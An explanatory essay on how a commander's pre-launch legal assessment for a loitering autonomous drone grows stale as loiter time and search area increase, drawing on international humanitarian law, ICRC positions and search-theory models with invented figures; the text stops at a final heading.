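# How targeting judgments go out of date as time passes and the search area grows

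## What a person judges before launch and what a searching weapon leaves open

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Since about 1980, navies have had simple ones, such as radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Those guns stay with the ship, and a sailor can stop them. Other autonomous weapons fly over land or sea and search for targets. A person still decides to launch one, and under the law of war that person is expected to judge beforehand what the weapon may strike and which civilians are nearby. The weapon strikes later, at a place nobody chose. Lawyers, armed forces and diplomats disagree about how long the earlier judgment remains valid and how large an area it can cover.

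In a hypothetical case, an army is fighting over a farming district ten kilometres on each side, with two villages, a market town and one paved road. Its intelligence officers believe that enemy armoured vehicles scattered there overnight. At six in the morning a commander releases a drone carrying a warhead. The drone can circle the district for up to two hours, comparing its camera and heat-sensor readings with a stored pattern for armoured vehicles, and it dives on the first match. Enemy jamming blocks the radio link, so the drone sends no pictures back and the commander cannot recall it. It dives at 7.40, and she learns only afterwards where it came down and what it hit.

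Before six she had to judge whether the objects the drone might hit would be lawful targets, where in the district the civilians were, how much harm to them she should expect from a strike, and what her army would gain by it. Together, these judgments are a targeting assessment. She based hers on aerial photographs from half past five and a report that most of the villagers had left. She then activated the weapon by releasing the drone. Activation is the last human act before the weapon can select and strike targets by itself.

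### The facts that the rules depend on

The commander's questions come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Three of its principles bear on her decision, and all that matters here is how heavily they depend on facts about a particular place at a particular moment.

Distinction is the rule that an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object's status can therefore change over time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization with a mandate to promote this law, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International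 Humanitarian Law* (2026) that if destroying an object does not yet offer an advantage, or no longer does, the object is not a military objective and attacking it is illegal. A person's status can change even faster, sometimes within seconds, because a soldier who surrenders or is left defenceless by wounds gains protection from attack.

The definition comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Some major military powers, including the United States, have never ratified it. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*, the same rule exists in similar terms in customary law and binds every state, including those that have not ratified the protocol.

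Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both are forecasts, and both can change. The number of civilians a blast will hurt depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, which varies with place and time. The military advantage also varies, since destroying an armoured vehicle an hour before its unit attacks is worth more than destroying it after the unit has given up the district. The commander also cannot simply add up the gains from everything her weapons might hit. On the ICRC's reading, she may weigh a strike's advantage in light of a larger attack only if the strikes belong together, as when several weapons target the radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise, she must judge each strike separately.

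Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is wrong or the harm excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The ICRC adds that the information behind these steps must be current up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. If a convoy of buses enters the district at half past six and a scout reports it, the invented commander ought to call the drone off, but the jamming prevents her. The rules on precautions may also have required her to use a different weapon, if she could feasibly have used one that let a person intervene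 before the strike and so reduced the danger to civilians.

### A chosen building and a target profile

Suppose instead that the army had wanted to destroy a headquarters in the market town with a guided bomb. The planners know the address and can watch the building for days, count the people who go in and out, find out what stands next door, pick an hour when the street is usually empty, and estimate how far the blast will reach. They may get any of this wrong, but every legal judgment they have to make concerns one known place at roughly one known moment.

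The commander with the drone has a target profile instead of an address. A target profile is the generalized sensor pattern that triggers a strike, such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. The sensors may register heat, light, movement, speed, weight or sound, and the matching can be crude or sophisticated and need not involve artificial intelligence. Because a match with a kind of object sets off the strike, the ICRC observes, users do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger it or exactly when and where. The commander chose to target armoured vehicles in one district before eight o'clock. She could not control or know whether the vehicle would be in a field or outside a bakery.

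*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026), a legal study from the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target falls into a lawful category, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. Sari calls the last task individuation. For the headquarters building, people can do all four before the bomb leaves the aircraft. For the drone, the commander can do the legal classification in advance, since enemy armoured vehicles are military objectives as a class, but she cannot do the individuation, because at six o'clock there is no individual vehicle to confirm. Sari gives the example of a rocket launcher. Knowing that launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. Sari and the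 ICRC agree that this gap exists, but they draw different conclusions from it about when the duty to verify ends.

The contrast depends on the size of the search area as well as on elapsed time. An assessment of a chosen target can also fail. A cruise missile may fly toward fixed coordinates for an hour or more, and a school bus can stop outside the building in the meantime. But whoever launched the missile knows which building to keep watching, while the drone's commander would have to watch the whole district.

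Official definitions draw the line in about the same place. As Sari reports, the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons classifies a weapon separately, as semi-autonomous, if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A June 2026 draft text from the government experts who discuss these weapons under a United Nations arms convention excludes a system altogether when the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The word "group" looks elastic, but Sari reads the exclusion as covering concrete objects, not categories. On that reading, the commander's drone is an autonomous weapon system even if she says that the armoured vehicles in this district are a group and that she determined it.

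Similar weapons can fall on either side of this line. The American HARM missile homes in on the emissions of a radar that its operator has already identified. The Israeli Harpy flies to an area set before launch, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signals and attacks a match. Both weapons end by diving on a radar, but only the Harpy can be launched by someone who doesn't know which radar it will attack. The same weapon might even fall on either side depending on its settings. Sari notes that if an operator widened a homing missile's release settings so that it could attack any radar of a certain type within an area, the missile would start to move into the Harpy's category.

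Landmines are harder to classify. The ICRC counts mines that their victims set off as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a sensor triggers the explosion and no person intervenes. Sari leaves them out because a mine doesn't compare candidate targets and only reacts to whatever touches it. The ICRC's grouping is more useful for studying how judgments go out of date, because the person who lays a mine also decides in advance on a later explosion, without knowing who or what will set it off.

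### Vehicles that are military all day and vehicles that are military this morning

How much the commander can decide in advance depends a good deal on what she has told the drone to look for. Tanks, warships, military radars and fighter jets are military objectives by nature, meaning that they are military in themselves. Other objects are civilian and become targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel where troops are temporarily staying, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A hotel that was a target only because troops were staying there stops being one when they leave, although its shape has not changed.

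Vehicles show the problem best. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, the vehicle makes a military contribution only while it does that job. Once the soldiers have got out and the owner has it back, it is a civilian object again, but it looks the same to a heat sensor. An assessment at 6:00 that "the white van on the north road is carrying troops" could be sound when made and wrong by 6:30. Purpose is even harder to assess, because it depends on what the enemy intends to do with an object, and nobody can write the clues to that intention into a sensor pattern. Where doubt remains about an object that normally serves civilians, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

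Suppose the enemy in the invented district has few armoured vehicles and moves its men in utility trucks. The commander could load a profile for trucks, but families leaving the villages would be driving trucks too, and the ICRC regards the risk of hitting them as high. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack, which IHL prohibits, to activate a weapon against a type of enemy vehicle, such as a troop carrier, when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It takes the same view of activating a weapon without knowing what else might match the profile.

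Armed forces have mostly avoided this problem so far. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, and most of these weapons operate where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. A person supervises almost all of them in real time. The hypothetical drone also targets only objects that are military by nature, but it operates where civilians could be present and without real-time supervision.

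If the first condition is met, the commander's answer to "is this a military object?" will probably still be right when the weapon strikes, because a tank at six o'clock will still be a tank at 7.40. The answer can still change under the definition's second test, since destroying a burnt-out tank that its crew has abandoned for good may offer no advantage. Her other answers can go out of date even if the target is still a working tank. It may have moved from an orchard to the yard of a clinic, or the villagers who left on Tuesday may have come back this morning to feed their animals. "It only attacks tanks" answers her question about distinction, but not the question of who will be near the tank. This is easy to miss because the phrase sounds like an answer to all of her questions.

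### Two hours over a hundred square kilometres

How much the commander left open depends on the weapon's loiter time and search area. Loiter time is how long the weapon keeps searching after activation, here up to two hours. Search area is the ground, sea or airspace in which it may find and strike a target, here a hundred square kilometres. The commander had to be right about every place in the district where an armoured vehicle might turn up, at every minute until eight, whereas the planners of the guided bomb had to be right about one building at one time.

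The remaining quantity is the rate of change, or how many times per hour the facts behind the assessment change. Military and legal writing tends to use the word "dynamic" for this, but a rate can in principle be measured. If a civilian car enters or leaves the hypothetical district every two minutes, traffic alone produces thirty changes an hour. Most will not matter to any strike, but some might, and the commander cannot know in advance which ones.

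The three quantities can offset one another. A two-hour search over empty desert may leave less open than a ten-minute search over the market town at opening time. Even so, the ICRC says all three increase the chance that a judgment made at activation will go out of date, and it wants legal limits on time and area.

An assessment is stale when its facts may have changed since somebody made it and the assessor has not learned of any change. A stale assessment can still be correct. At 7.40 the district may look exactly as it did in the photographs, and the vehicle under the drone may be a tank alone in a field, in a strike the commander would have ordered herself had she been watching. The tank may also be in the clinic yard, and she cannot tell which is true until the report comes in.

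A commander's earlier judgment governs a later strike, roughly, while the object hit and the people around it are still close enough to what she judged them to be that her approval at six o'clock counts as approval of this strike. The law gives no figure in minutes or square kilometres for when the judgment stops governing. Sari points out that in a 2021 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac treated three questions as unsettled: how far ahead of a strike a person may make the assessment, how long it remains valid after activation, and whether anyone has to keep it up to date once the weapon is searching.

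## How an assessment of an area goes out of date

Suppose that at six o'clock the commander in the hypothetical district believed that a tank in an orchard belonged to the enemy, that nobody lived within 300 metres of it, and that destroying it would weaken an attack her army expected that afternoon. By 7.40, when the drone struck, any one of these beliefs could have become false while the others remained true.

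The parts of an assessment therefore go out of date at different rates. A target's position can change within a minute, while its legal status may stay the same for hours or years. The number of civilians present varies with the hour and the day of the week, and the military value of a strike can depend on events far outside the district. Simple models of the first three show what makes each go out of date and roughly how quickly. Every speed and rate in these models is invented. A real staff would need its own figures and would often struggle to get them.

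### Information with a deadline

Armed forces already assume that information goes out of date. The rule of thumb in *Commander's Intelligence Requirements*, a US military briefing slide, is that information from 24 hours ago may be good enough at theatre level, where a headquarters directs a whole war zone. For a battalion of several hundred soldiers, information from 15 minutes ago may be too old. The difference makes sense because a theatre headquarters needs to know where the enemy's divisions are, and divisions move slowly, while a battalion needs to know which house the machine gun is in, which can change within minutes.

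American intelligence staffs also work to a deadline called the "latest time information is of value". Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual for this work, *Joint and National Intelligence Support to Military Operations* (2017), a collection manager adds up the time needed to select an aircraft or other source, send the order, prepare the mission, carry it out, analyse the results and deliver them. If the total runs past the deadline, the manager leaves that source out of the plan.

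Suppose the commander's staff asked for photographs at 4.45, with a deadline of 6.00. Selecting an aircraft took five minutes, sending the order ten, preparing the flight twenty and reaching the district ten. The crew took the pictures at 5.30, analysts spent twenty minutes on them and delivery took another five, so the commander had them at 5.55. The photographs met their deadline, but the scene was 25 minutes old when she first saw it and 30 minutes old when she released the drone.

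The deadline also applies to a particular decision, in this case her decision about activation at six o'clock. The strike at 7.40 was still based on the same photographs. The scout's report of buses at half past six would have come too late for activation, but it could have mattered more to the strike than anything in the photographs.

Staffs that direct artillery and aircraft also limit the age of target reports. Under the US Department of the Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), they check a newly detected target against "target selection standards" before they pass it to a firing unit. In the documentation of Palantir, an American company that sells software to armed forces, such a standard includes the maximum error in the target's location, in metres, and the maximum age of the intelligence, in seconds. Users can write separate standards for mobile and immobile targets, so an army could reject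 a five-minute-old report on a truck and accept a day-old report on a bunker. But a staff can apply these standards only to a target that somebody has already reported. When the drone finds a vehicle by itself at 7.40, no staff officer checks the age of the information about the surrounding area.

### Where a vehicle could have gone

Suppose that analysts locate a vehicle to within a distance r₀ and then lose sight of it. If its top speed is v, then after a time t it could be anywhere in a circle of area

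π(r₀ + vt)²

In this example, r₀ is 0.1 km and v is 40 km/h, both invented. The circle covers about 0.03 km² at the moment of the sighting, nearly 2 km² after one minute, about 144 km² after ten minutes and about 5,050 km² after an hour. Once the initial error no longer matters much, doubling the wait quadruples the area. A vehicle last seen at the centre of the commander's district could reach any corner of it in under eleven minutes. Her photographs were thirty minutes old at activation, so by this estimate she no longer knew where in the district any one vehicle was, even before the drone began searching.

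An assessment can also go out of date within seconds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US instruction on estimating civilian harm, treats moving targets as inherently riskier than fixed ones because of the weapon's flight time, the delay between clearance and launch, and the target's speed and manoeuvres. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers about 330 metres in thirty seconds.

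The mathematics of searching an area comes largely from submarine hunting. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked on the problem for the US Navy during the Second World War and set out the theory in 1946. In the simplest case, if a searcher sweeps a strip of width W along a random path of length L through an area A, the chance of finding a stationary target there is 1 − e^(−WL/A). Suppose the commander's drone flies at 100 km/h and sees a strip 1 km wide (both figures are invented). In two hours it sweeps a strip of 200 km², twice the area of the district, which gives it an 86% chance of finding any given parked vehicle. The chance is below 100% because a random path crosses some ground several times and misses other ground.

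If the target is running away, A keeps growing. Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, examined a formula for this case. The classic example is the "flaming datum", where a submarine has just given away its position, often by setting a ship on fire, and flees while the hunters are still on their way. The target moves at speed U. The searcher arrives after a delay τ and then sweeps at speed V. In each short interval, the chance of detection is the area just swept divided by the area of the circle at that moment. If one adds up these chances from τ to a later time t, and treats successive intervals as independent, the probability of having found the target is

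1 − e^(−(VW/πU²)(1/τ − 1/t))

As the search goes on, 1/t shrinks towards zero and the probability levels off. A searcher who starts late will probably fail however long the search lasts, because the circle grows faster than anyone can sweep it. With the same drone, and a vehicle fleeing at 40 km/h over open country, the highest probability the search can reach is 70% if it starts one minute after the last sighting, 21% after five minutes and 4% after thirty.

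Washburn doubted the independence assumption because a searcher and a target move along continuous paths and can't jump to a new random spot from one moment to the next. He tested the formula between 1978 and 1980 on officer-students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, who steered dots around a screen with joysticks. The evader had a ten-second head start, and each trial ended with a capture or after sixty seconds. In three of four combinations of speed and sweep width, the capture times fitted the formula well enough to pass a standard statistical test. In the fourth, the pursuers did clearly worse than predicted, perhaps because lack of skill hurt pursuers more than evaders. Washburn decided to keep using the formula until a better one was found, at least where the evader knows when the search begins.

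The expanding circle is a worst case. To reach its edge, a driver has to leave at the moment of the sighting and drive straight at top speed without meeting a ditch, river or wood. A submarine captain who knows that the enemy has seen him might do something like that, but a tank crew who never noticed the aircraft may stay in the orchard all day. If a vehicle keeps to the district's one paved road, after ten minutes it could be anywhere on about 13 km of road, which is far easier to check than 144 km² of land.

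A vehicle that wanders also gets away from its starting point more slowly than one that flees. Suppose that it drives at 40 km/h but picks a new direction at random every three minutes. Each leg is 2 km long. Because the legs partly cancel out, the vehicle's typical distance from the start (the root mean square) grows only with the square root of the number of legs. This distance is 4 km after 12 minutes and 8 km after 48 minutes, by which time a fleeing vehicle would have gone 32 km. After an hour, a circle of about 750 km² would contain the wandering vehicle with 95% probability, compared with the 5,050 km² needed in the worst case.

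Over many legs, this kind of wandering approaches what mathematicians call diffusion. *Probability of Success in the Search for a Moving Target*, a technical note in operations research, considers a searcher on a known path and a diffusing target. Even this problem generally has no exact solution, and the note gives an approximation that works when the random motion is weak. Theory for moving targets was slow to develop. In a history published by INFORMS (2017), a professional society for operations research, the analyst Lawrence Stone recalls that when he began studying the subject, most results applied to stationary targets. Optimal plans for moving targets existed only for a few simple kinds of motion, such as a target hopping at random between two cells.

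A search that finds nothing is also evidence. In *Search for a Moving Target*, Woodward presents a model that updates the target's probable position throughout a search, accounting for both its movement and the places already searched without success. If the 5.30 photographs showed an empty road, the commander had reason to think that no tank was on it. That evidence also goes out of date, because a tank could have pulled onto the road at 5.31.

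The commander's drone has an easier job than Washburn's pursuers because it only needs to find a vehicle that matches, not the particular tank in the photographs. It has a good chance of finding one if several vehicles stay in the district, but that vehicle may be in surroundings that nobody looked at. A judgment that there were tanks in the district could have stayed true all morning, but a judgment that they were in orchards, well away from houses, could have become false within minutes.

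### Whether a van is still carrying troops

For legal status, the important quantity is how often objects change hands. Take a civilian van that soldiers have borrowed. Suppose that vans like it leave military use at a rate α and enter it at a rate β. If the van was certainly in military use at the start, the chance that it is in military use after a time t is

p(t) = b + (1 − b)e^(−(α+β)t), where b = β/(α+β)

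The share b is the base rate, the fraction of time such a van spends in military use over the long run. Let α be 0.5 per hour and β be 0.05 per hour. These values are also invented. A spell of military use then lasts two hours on average, and the van spends an average of twenty hours in civilian use before the next one. It is in military use for two hours in every twenty-two, so b is about 9%.

The chance that the van is still in military use is 78% after thirty minutes, 50% after just under an hour and a half, and 19% after four hours. It then levels off at 9% rather than zero, because soldiers may take the van again. By that stage, the commander can infer no more about this van from the old sighting than she would assume about any other van of the same kind. If she had treated the van as a target based on the 5.30 photographs, the chance that it was still in military use at the time of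 a 7.40 strike would be 37%.

For a tank, α is close to zero. If one working tank in a thousand stops being a military objective each hour, a given tank has a 99.8% chance of still being one after two hours. The same calculation is therefore a reason to trust an advance judgment about the legal status of tanks and to doubt one about vans.

The formula assumes certainty at the start, which intelligence officers rarely have. If they were only 90% sure at the start that the van was carrying troops, the figure after thirty minutes is 71% instead of 78%. After a mistaken strike on a family's van, it may be hard to tell whether the identification was wrong from the beginning or was correct but went out of date.

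Constant rates are a bigger simplification. They mean that a van that has carried soldiers for three hours is no closer to the end of its trip than one that has just picked them up. Suppose instead that every troop journey takes exactly two hours and that analysts saw the van as it set off. The van would be a lawful target for the whole two hours, so the model's 78% after thirty minutes would be too low. Just after the journey ended, the model would still give 39%, when the right figure would be close to zero. Staff who knew how long the enemy's journeys took could estimate the probability much more accurately than a smooth curve does.

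Vans may also change status together. Suppose each of twenty vans has a 45% chance of still carrying troops when the drone strikes, so the expected number carrying troops is nine. If all twenty belong to one unit and follow one order, the true number may well be twenty or none, and a commander who expected a mixture would be wrong.

### Who has come into the district

The standard American method for estimating civilian harm deals mainly with things that don't move. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, analysts draw a radius around the aimpoint, based on the weapon's effects, and check whether any protected or civilian objects fall inside it. If any do, they move to a more detailed analysis. The method does not account for people whose presence analysts can't predict with reasonable certainty, such as people in passing cars or walking down the street. The instruction also calls for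 "pattern of life" analysis, the study of daily routines, to identify gatherings of civilians near the target and avoid striking them where possible.

For moving targets, the instruction also lets analysts draw the radius around each building of concern near the target's likely route, instead of around the target. This produces a map of places where a strike would carry a high risk. The commander could map the clinic and the two villages this way before six o'clock. The map would probably still be accurate at eight because buildings don't move, but it would not show people in the open, such as a family eating breakfast in a field.

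A third model covers people like that family. Suppose that civilians arrive unseen at a rate λ per square kilometre per hour. Over an area A and a time T, the chance of at least one arrival is

1 − e^(−λAT)

Let λ be 0.02, another invented figure, which gives two arrivals an hour over the whole district. An arrival here means something that would change the commander's estimate of harm and that nobody reports to her, such as a family returning to a farmhouse. Ordinary passing traffic would be far more frequent.

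| Area | After 15 minutes | After 2 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km² | 0.5% | 4% |
| 100 km² | 39% | 98% |

The planners of the guided bomb can rely on the statement "nobody new has arrived" because they care about roughly one square kilometre for a quarter of an hour. It is almost certainly false for the commander by eight o'clock.

However, the 98% is not the chance that the drone will hurt an unseen arrival. Suppose its warhead endangers people within 100 metres, a circle of about 0.03 km². If the strike lands at a random spot after 100 minutes, the chance that somebody has newly arrived inside that circle is about 0.1%. Both numbers come from the same model, and someone arguing about limits on search area could quote either. The 0.1% is right only if the locations of strikes and arrivals are unrelated, and in a real district they often wouldn't be. Tanks and families use the same roads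 and shelter near buildings, and an arriving vehicle could itself trigger the sensors. The real risk to new arrivals is probably well above 0.1%, by an amount that depends on the ground and the target profile.

The table also helps separate the effect of area from the effect of time. Over two hours, each square kilometre has a 4% chance of a new arrival, whether the drone is allowed to search only that square or ninety-nine others as well. Adding hills to the search area doesn't make the information about the clinic go out of date any faster, but it does add more places where the commander's assessment could be wrong.

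A larger search area also tends to contain more civilian objects that could wrongly trigger the weapon. Suppose that an average of one civilian object per 50 km², perhaps a tracked excavator, looks enough like an armoured vehicle to set it off. A search area of 10 km² then has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and the 100 km² district has an 86% chance. This problem exists at the moment of activation, even with up-to-date photographs, so it isn't caused by the assessment going out of date. Shortening the loiter time would give the drone less opportunity to find such objects, but wouldn't reduce the number in the area.

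Searching a larger area can indirectly make information older, because each place is looked at less often. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual distinguishes dwell time, how long a sensor can keep a target in view, from revisit time, how long it takes to come back for another look. Revisit times may run from hours to days. Suppose that one surveillance aircraft examines a square kilometre each minute. If it watches only the square kilometre around the headquarters, its last look is never more than a minute old. If it has to cover the whole district, each round takes 100 minutes, and the latest picture of a randomly chosen field is 50 minutes old on average. With enough aircraft, an army could search a larger area without its pictures getting any older, though the larger area would still add places and wrong triggers. A rule that limited only the area would not account for how often each place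 is revisited.

Repeated looks are also the only way to measure λ, because a single photograph shows where people are but gives no rate. According to the manual, planners sometimes build in a delay between two looks because they suspect that something will change. A staff could use the same technique to count arrivals, but it would need patience. At the invented rate of two arrivals an hour over the district, about one hour in seven would pass with none. A commander who watched during one of those hours might wrongly conclude that the district was quiet.

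### What the strike is still worth

The remaining belief was that destroying the tank would weaken an attack that afternoon. *Army Targeting*, a Department of the Army manual, has staffs rank enemy assets by "target value analysis", which judges how much each asset matters to what the enemy is trying to do. The analysis depends on the most current intelligence, and staffs refine it continually as the enemy situation changes. According to the manual, a target's real importance lies in its relationship to other targets. An air-defence battery, for example, may depend on radar coverage, supplies and a command post somewhere else.

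A strike can therefore lose its value while nothing near the target changes. If another unit destroys the enemy's fuel trucks 15 kilometres away at a quarter to seven, there may be no attack that afternoon. The tank is still in the orchard, and a camera pointed at it for the whole hour would have shown no change. Changes in position, use and civilian presence leave some trace at the scene, but to learn about a change in value, the commander has to know how the rest of the battle is going.

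Value can also rise. If the enemy brings its attack forward to eight o'clock, destroying the tank at 7.40 is worth more than the commander thought at six. A constant rate would describe these changes poorly, because value tends to change suddenly when somebody gives an order to withdraw or agrees to a truce. That's why there is no formula for value here like those for position, status and arrivals.

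Army staffs judge a target's value by how useful striking it would be to their own plan. This is broader than the advantage that counts in the proportionality test, but the two overlap enough that a target's loss of value over time matters legally. Suppose the commander accepted a risk to a farmhouse at the edge of the orchard because she expected the tank to join the attack. Without the attack, the same risk might be excessive, even if no more civilians have arrived.

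### Markets, curfews and mass flight

The three formulas treat changes as unrelated events that happen at a constant average rate, but civilian life follows a timetable. If the town's market opens at seven, hundreds of people may come into one square kilometre within half an hour, while the fields around it empty. An average rate for the whole district would be too low for the town and too high for the fields. Because the market is predictable, it is easier to plan around than a random arrival. A commander who knows the opening time can end the search before seven or leave the town out of the search area. Planning is harder when she doesn't know the timetable.

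Photographs taken during a curfew are a poor guide to how busy an area will be once the curfew ends. If it ends at six, pictures from half past five accurately show empty streets, but they show the district at its least typical. Analysts who estimated an arrival rate from several nights of such pictures would get a figure near zero, just before the real rate rises sharply. More photographs from the same hours would only make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

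In a mass flight, people leave when they see their neighbours leaving, so arrivals stop being independent. Suppose that on nine mornings out of ten nobody enters the district before eight, and on the tenth a convoy of forty cars comes through. The average is four cars a morning, the same as two an hour for two hours. The model, which assumes independent arrivals, gives a 98% chance of at least one arrival, when the true chance is 10%. But when the convoy comes, the road is full of families, and the possible harm is much greater than an estimate based on four scattered cars would suggest. The fighting can also cause the flight, in which case a rate that analysts measured on a calm day no longer applies.

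The same kind of dependence links the four parts of the assessment. If position, status, civilian presence and military value each have a 90% chance of being as the commander judged them, the chance that all four are is 66% only if they change independently. Suppose that the enemy orders a retreat at 6.45. The tank leaves the orchard for the road, the drivers of the borrowed vans drop off the soldiers and go home, villagers who hear the engines start to flee, and the afternoon attack is cancelled. If such retreats were the only source of change, there would be a 90% chance that all four judgments still held and a 10% chance that all four were wrong. The commander could then learn a lot from a single fact about the enemy, such as whether its headquarters was still transmitting from the same place, whereas she would have to check each part separately if they changed independently.

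## The case that time, area and change decide whether the human judgment still governs

After the enemy's retreat at 6.45, the commander's drone keeps searching until it finds a match. Suppose that at 7.40 it dives on a tank in a line of villagers' cars on the paved road. The commander released the drone, but she would have refused this strike if asked. The ICRC and several legal scholars argue that a person's judgment governs such strikes only if armed forces keep the search short, the area small and the surroundings predictable. Otherwise, a person has launched the weapon without anyone really judging the attack.

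### One assessment for every possible strike

The ICRC set out its legal case in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with an executive summary and editorial changes. The ICRC argues that the law of war depends on the decisions of people, because states and armed groups are abstract entities. Some rules on precautions expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can carry out technical tasks, such as matching a radar signal to a stored pattern, but a person has to determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the matching is good enough for it. That person remains accountable for both decisions.

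The ICRC adds that with an autonomous weapon system, people can make this assessment only before activation, because afterwards the weapon selects and strikes by itself. Lawyers disagree about when an attack legally begins, and the ICRC dates it from activation partly for this reason. "Only before activation" is exactly right for the commander's jammed drone but a little too strong for a weapon under live supervision, since a supervisor who sees buses arriving can reconsider and call off the strike.

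The commander doesn't know at six o'clock which vehicle the drone will hit, so she can't assess that strike alone. The ICRC says she must assess all the strikes that could happen, whoever or whatever might trigger them, over the whole area and period of the search. She must also allow for every relevant change she could reasonably foresee, such as the market opening at seven. That may not include a crowd fleeing a fire that breaks out at 7.15.

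According to the ICRC, a person can do this only under strict limits that reduce the number of possible outcomes. As a rough count, if the district is divided into 100 squares of one square kilometre and the two hours into eight quarter-hours, the strike could fall in any square during any quarter-hour, so the commander has 800 combinations of place and time to approve. If she limits the search to ten square kilometres and half an hour, she has 20. How many of these need separate judgments depends on how quickly the area changes. One judgment might do for all 800 in an empty desert, but in the market town a judgment made for 6.45 may be useless at 7.15.

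### The borrowed vehicle

The ICRC's example of a requisitioned vehicle shows how this applies to distinction, which requires whatever triggers the strike to be a military objective at the moment of the strike. Suppose the commander wants to add vans to the drone's target profile because the enemy has borrowed a white van to move soldiers. She may be able to establish at 6.00 that this van is a military objective, but by 7.40 its owner may be driving it home.

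The ICRC concludes that armed forces must limit these weapons to types of target whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. It rejects "sweeping or anticipatory classification" of most other objects. In support, it cites a study group of the International Law Association, which wrote in 2017 of an obligation to "continually validate" the nature of a proposed target. A commander therefore may not classify every white van in a district as a troop carrier for the next two hours.

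A shorter search would help, because fewer journeys would end before the drone struck. But a time limit can't help the drone tell borrowed vans from ordinary ones, so for vans the choice of target profile matters more than loiter time.

The problem is worse when the targets are people. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the enemy, but he remains protected if he steals for personal gain, and his movements could be the same in both cases. A sensor may also be unable to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it and fire. The United States and Canada treat a white flag as a request to negotiate, whereas France and Belgium treat it as surrender. Since a person's status can change within seconds, a judgment about it could go out of date within any useful loiter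 time. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Most tanks, by contrast, stay military objectives for far longer than two hours. If time and area matter much for a drone that hunts only tanks, the main reason must be the rules about harm to civilians nearby.

### The worst strike in the district

To judge proportionality, the commander has to forecast civilian harm without knowing where the tank will be. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that she could reasonably foresee, no matter how far away or how much later it happens. If the warhead cut a power line beside the road, the clinic's refrigerators could fail and its vaccines could spoil the next day. To foresee that, she would need to know that the drone might strike near the power line.

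The military advantage she weighs against this harm can also change, as it did when the enemy retreated. The ICRC adds that the advantage must be substantial and relatively close, not hypothetical.

Since the commander can't make this comparison for one particular strike, the ICRC requires her to ensure that every possible strike would pass the test. In practice she would have to look for the worst one. Suppose a tank could be in any of twenty places. In nineteen of them a strike would hurt nobody, but in the twentieth, behind a bakery, it would kill twenty people, far too many for one tank. She might accept the average of one death per strike, but the ICRC's test applies to every possible strike, so she has to remove the bakery from the search area, end the search before customers arrive or use a different weapon.

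If we judge a search by its worst possible strike, time and area matter regardless of the exact rate at which information goes out of date. When the commander adds ground or minutes to a search, she adds possible strikes and removes none, so the worst possible strike can only stay the same or get worse. This is true even though old information sometimes becomes accurate again. Photographs of empty streets taken at 5:30 a.m. may be badly wrong at noon and about right the next morning, but a drone that searches from one dawn to the next also searches at noon.

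By the same reasoning, a larger area isn't always more dangerous. If the commander adds fifty square kilometres of empty desert, she adds many possible strikes, but none worse than the one behind the bakery.

The ICRC wants users to keep the proportionality assessment valid by restricting these weapons to places without civilians and by limiting the number of strikes, the duration and the area. The first restriction probably matters most, because if no civilians or civilian property could be near the tank, its exact position hardly affects proportionality. But somebody also has to judge before activation that no civilians are there, and one family returning to a farmhouse can make that judgment false. Loiter time therefore still matters unless a fence, a patrol or the terrain keeps people out.

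### Duties that continue after launch

Precautions raise a different problem because some of them continue after launch. The ICRC holds that instructions given before an attack aren't enough on their own, because the duty to cancel the attack, where feasible, continues. The jamming leaves the commander no way to cancel it.

She could answer that nobody can feasibly recall a drone through jamming. The ICRC's reply is that the rules may have required her to choose a different weapon in the first place. Whether they did depends on what other weapons she had. If her only other option was artillery with a much larger blast, the drone might still have been the more careful choice.

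She also cannot easily know in advance which precautions she needs. If she knew the strike would fall near the bakery, she could warn the people there. A warning to the whole district might reach them, but it would also reach the tank crews.

Engineers can build some precautions into the weapon, such as a timer that switches it off, but in the ICRC's view these features don't fulfil the duty on their own. A timer would end the commander's search at eight but do nothing about buses that arrived at half past six. If no user can monitor and deactivate a weapon, the ICRC still wants it to destroy or neutralize itself, with a backup that switches it off.

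In its discussion of precautions, the ICRC expects a larger area, a longer duration and a more dynamic situation to increase both the likelihood and the scale of changes, with a heightened risk in and near populated areas. It offers no measurements, but simple models of movement, status and civilian arrivals support the same conclusion. However, the ICRC's case depends on knowing when the risk has become too great, as well as knowing that it grows.

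### An attack with a beginning and an end

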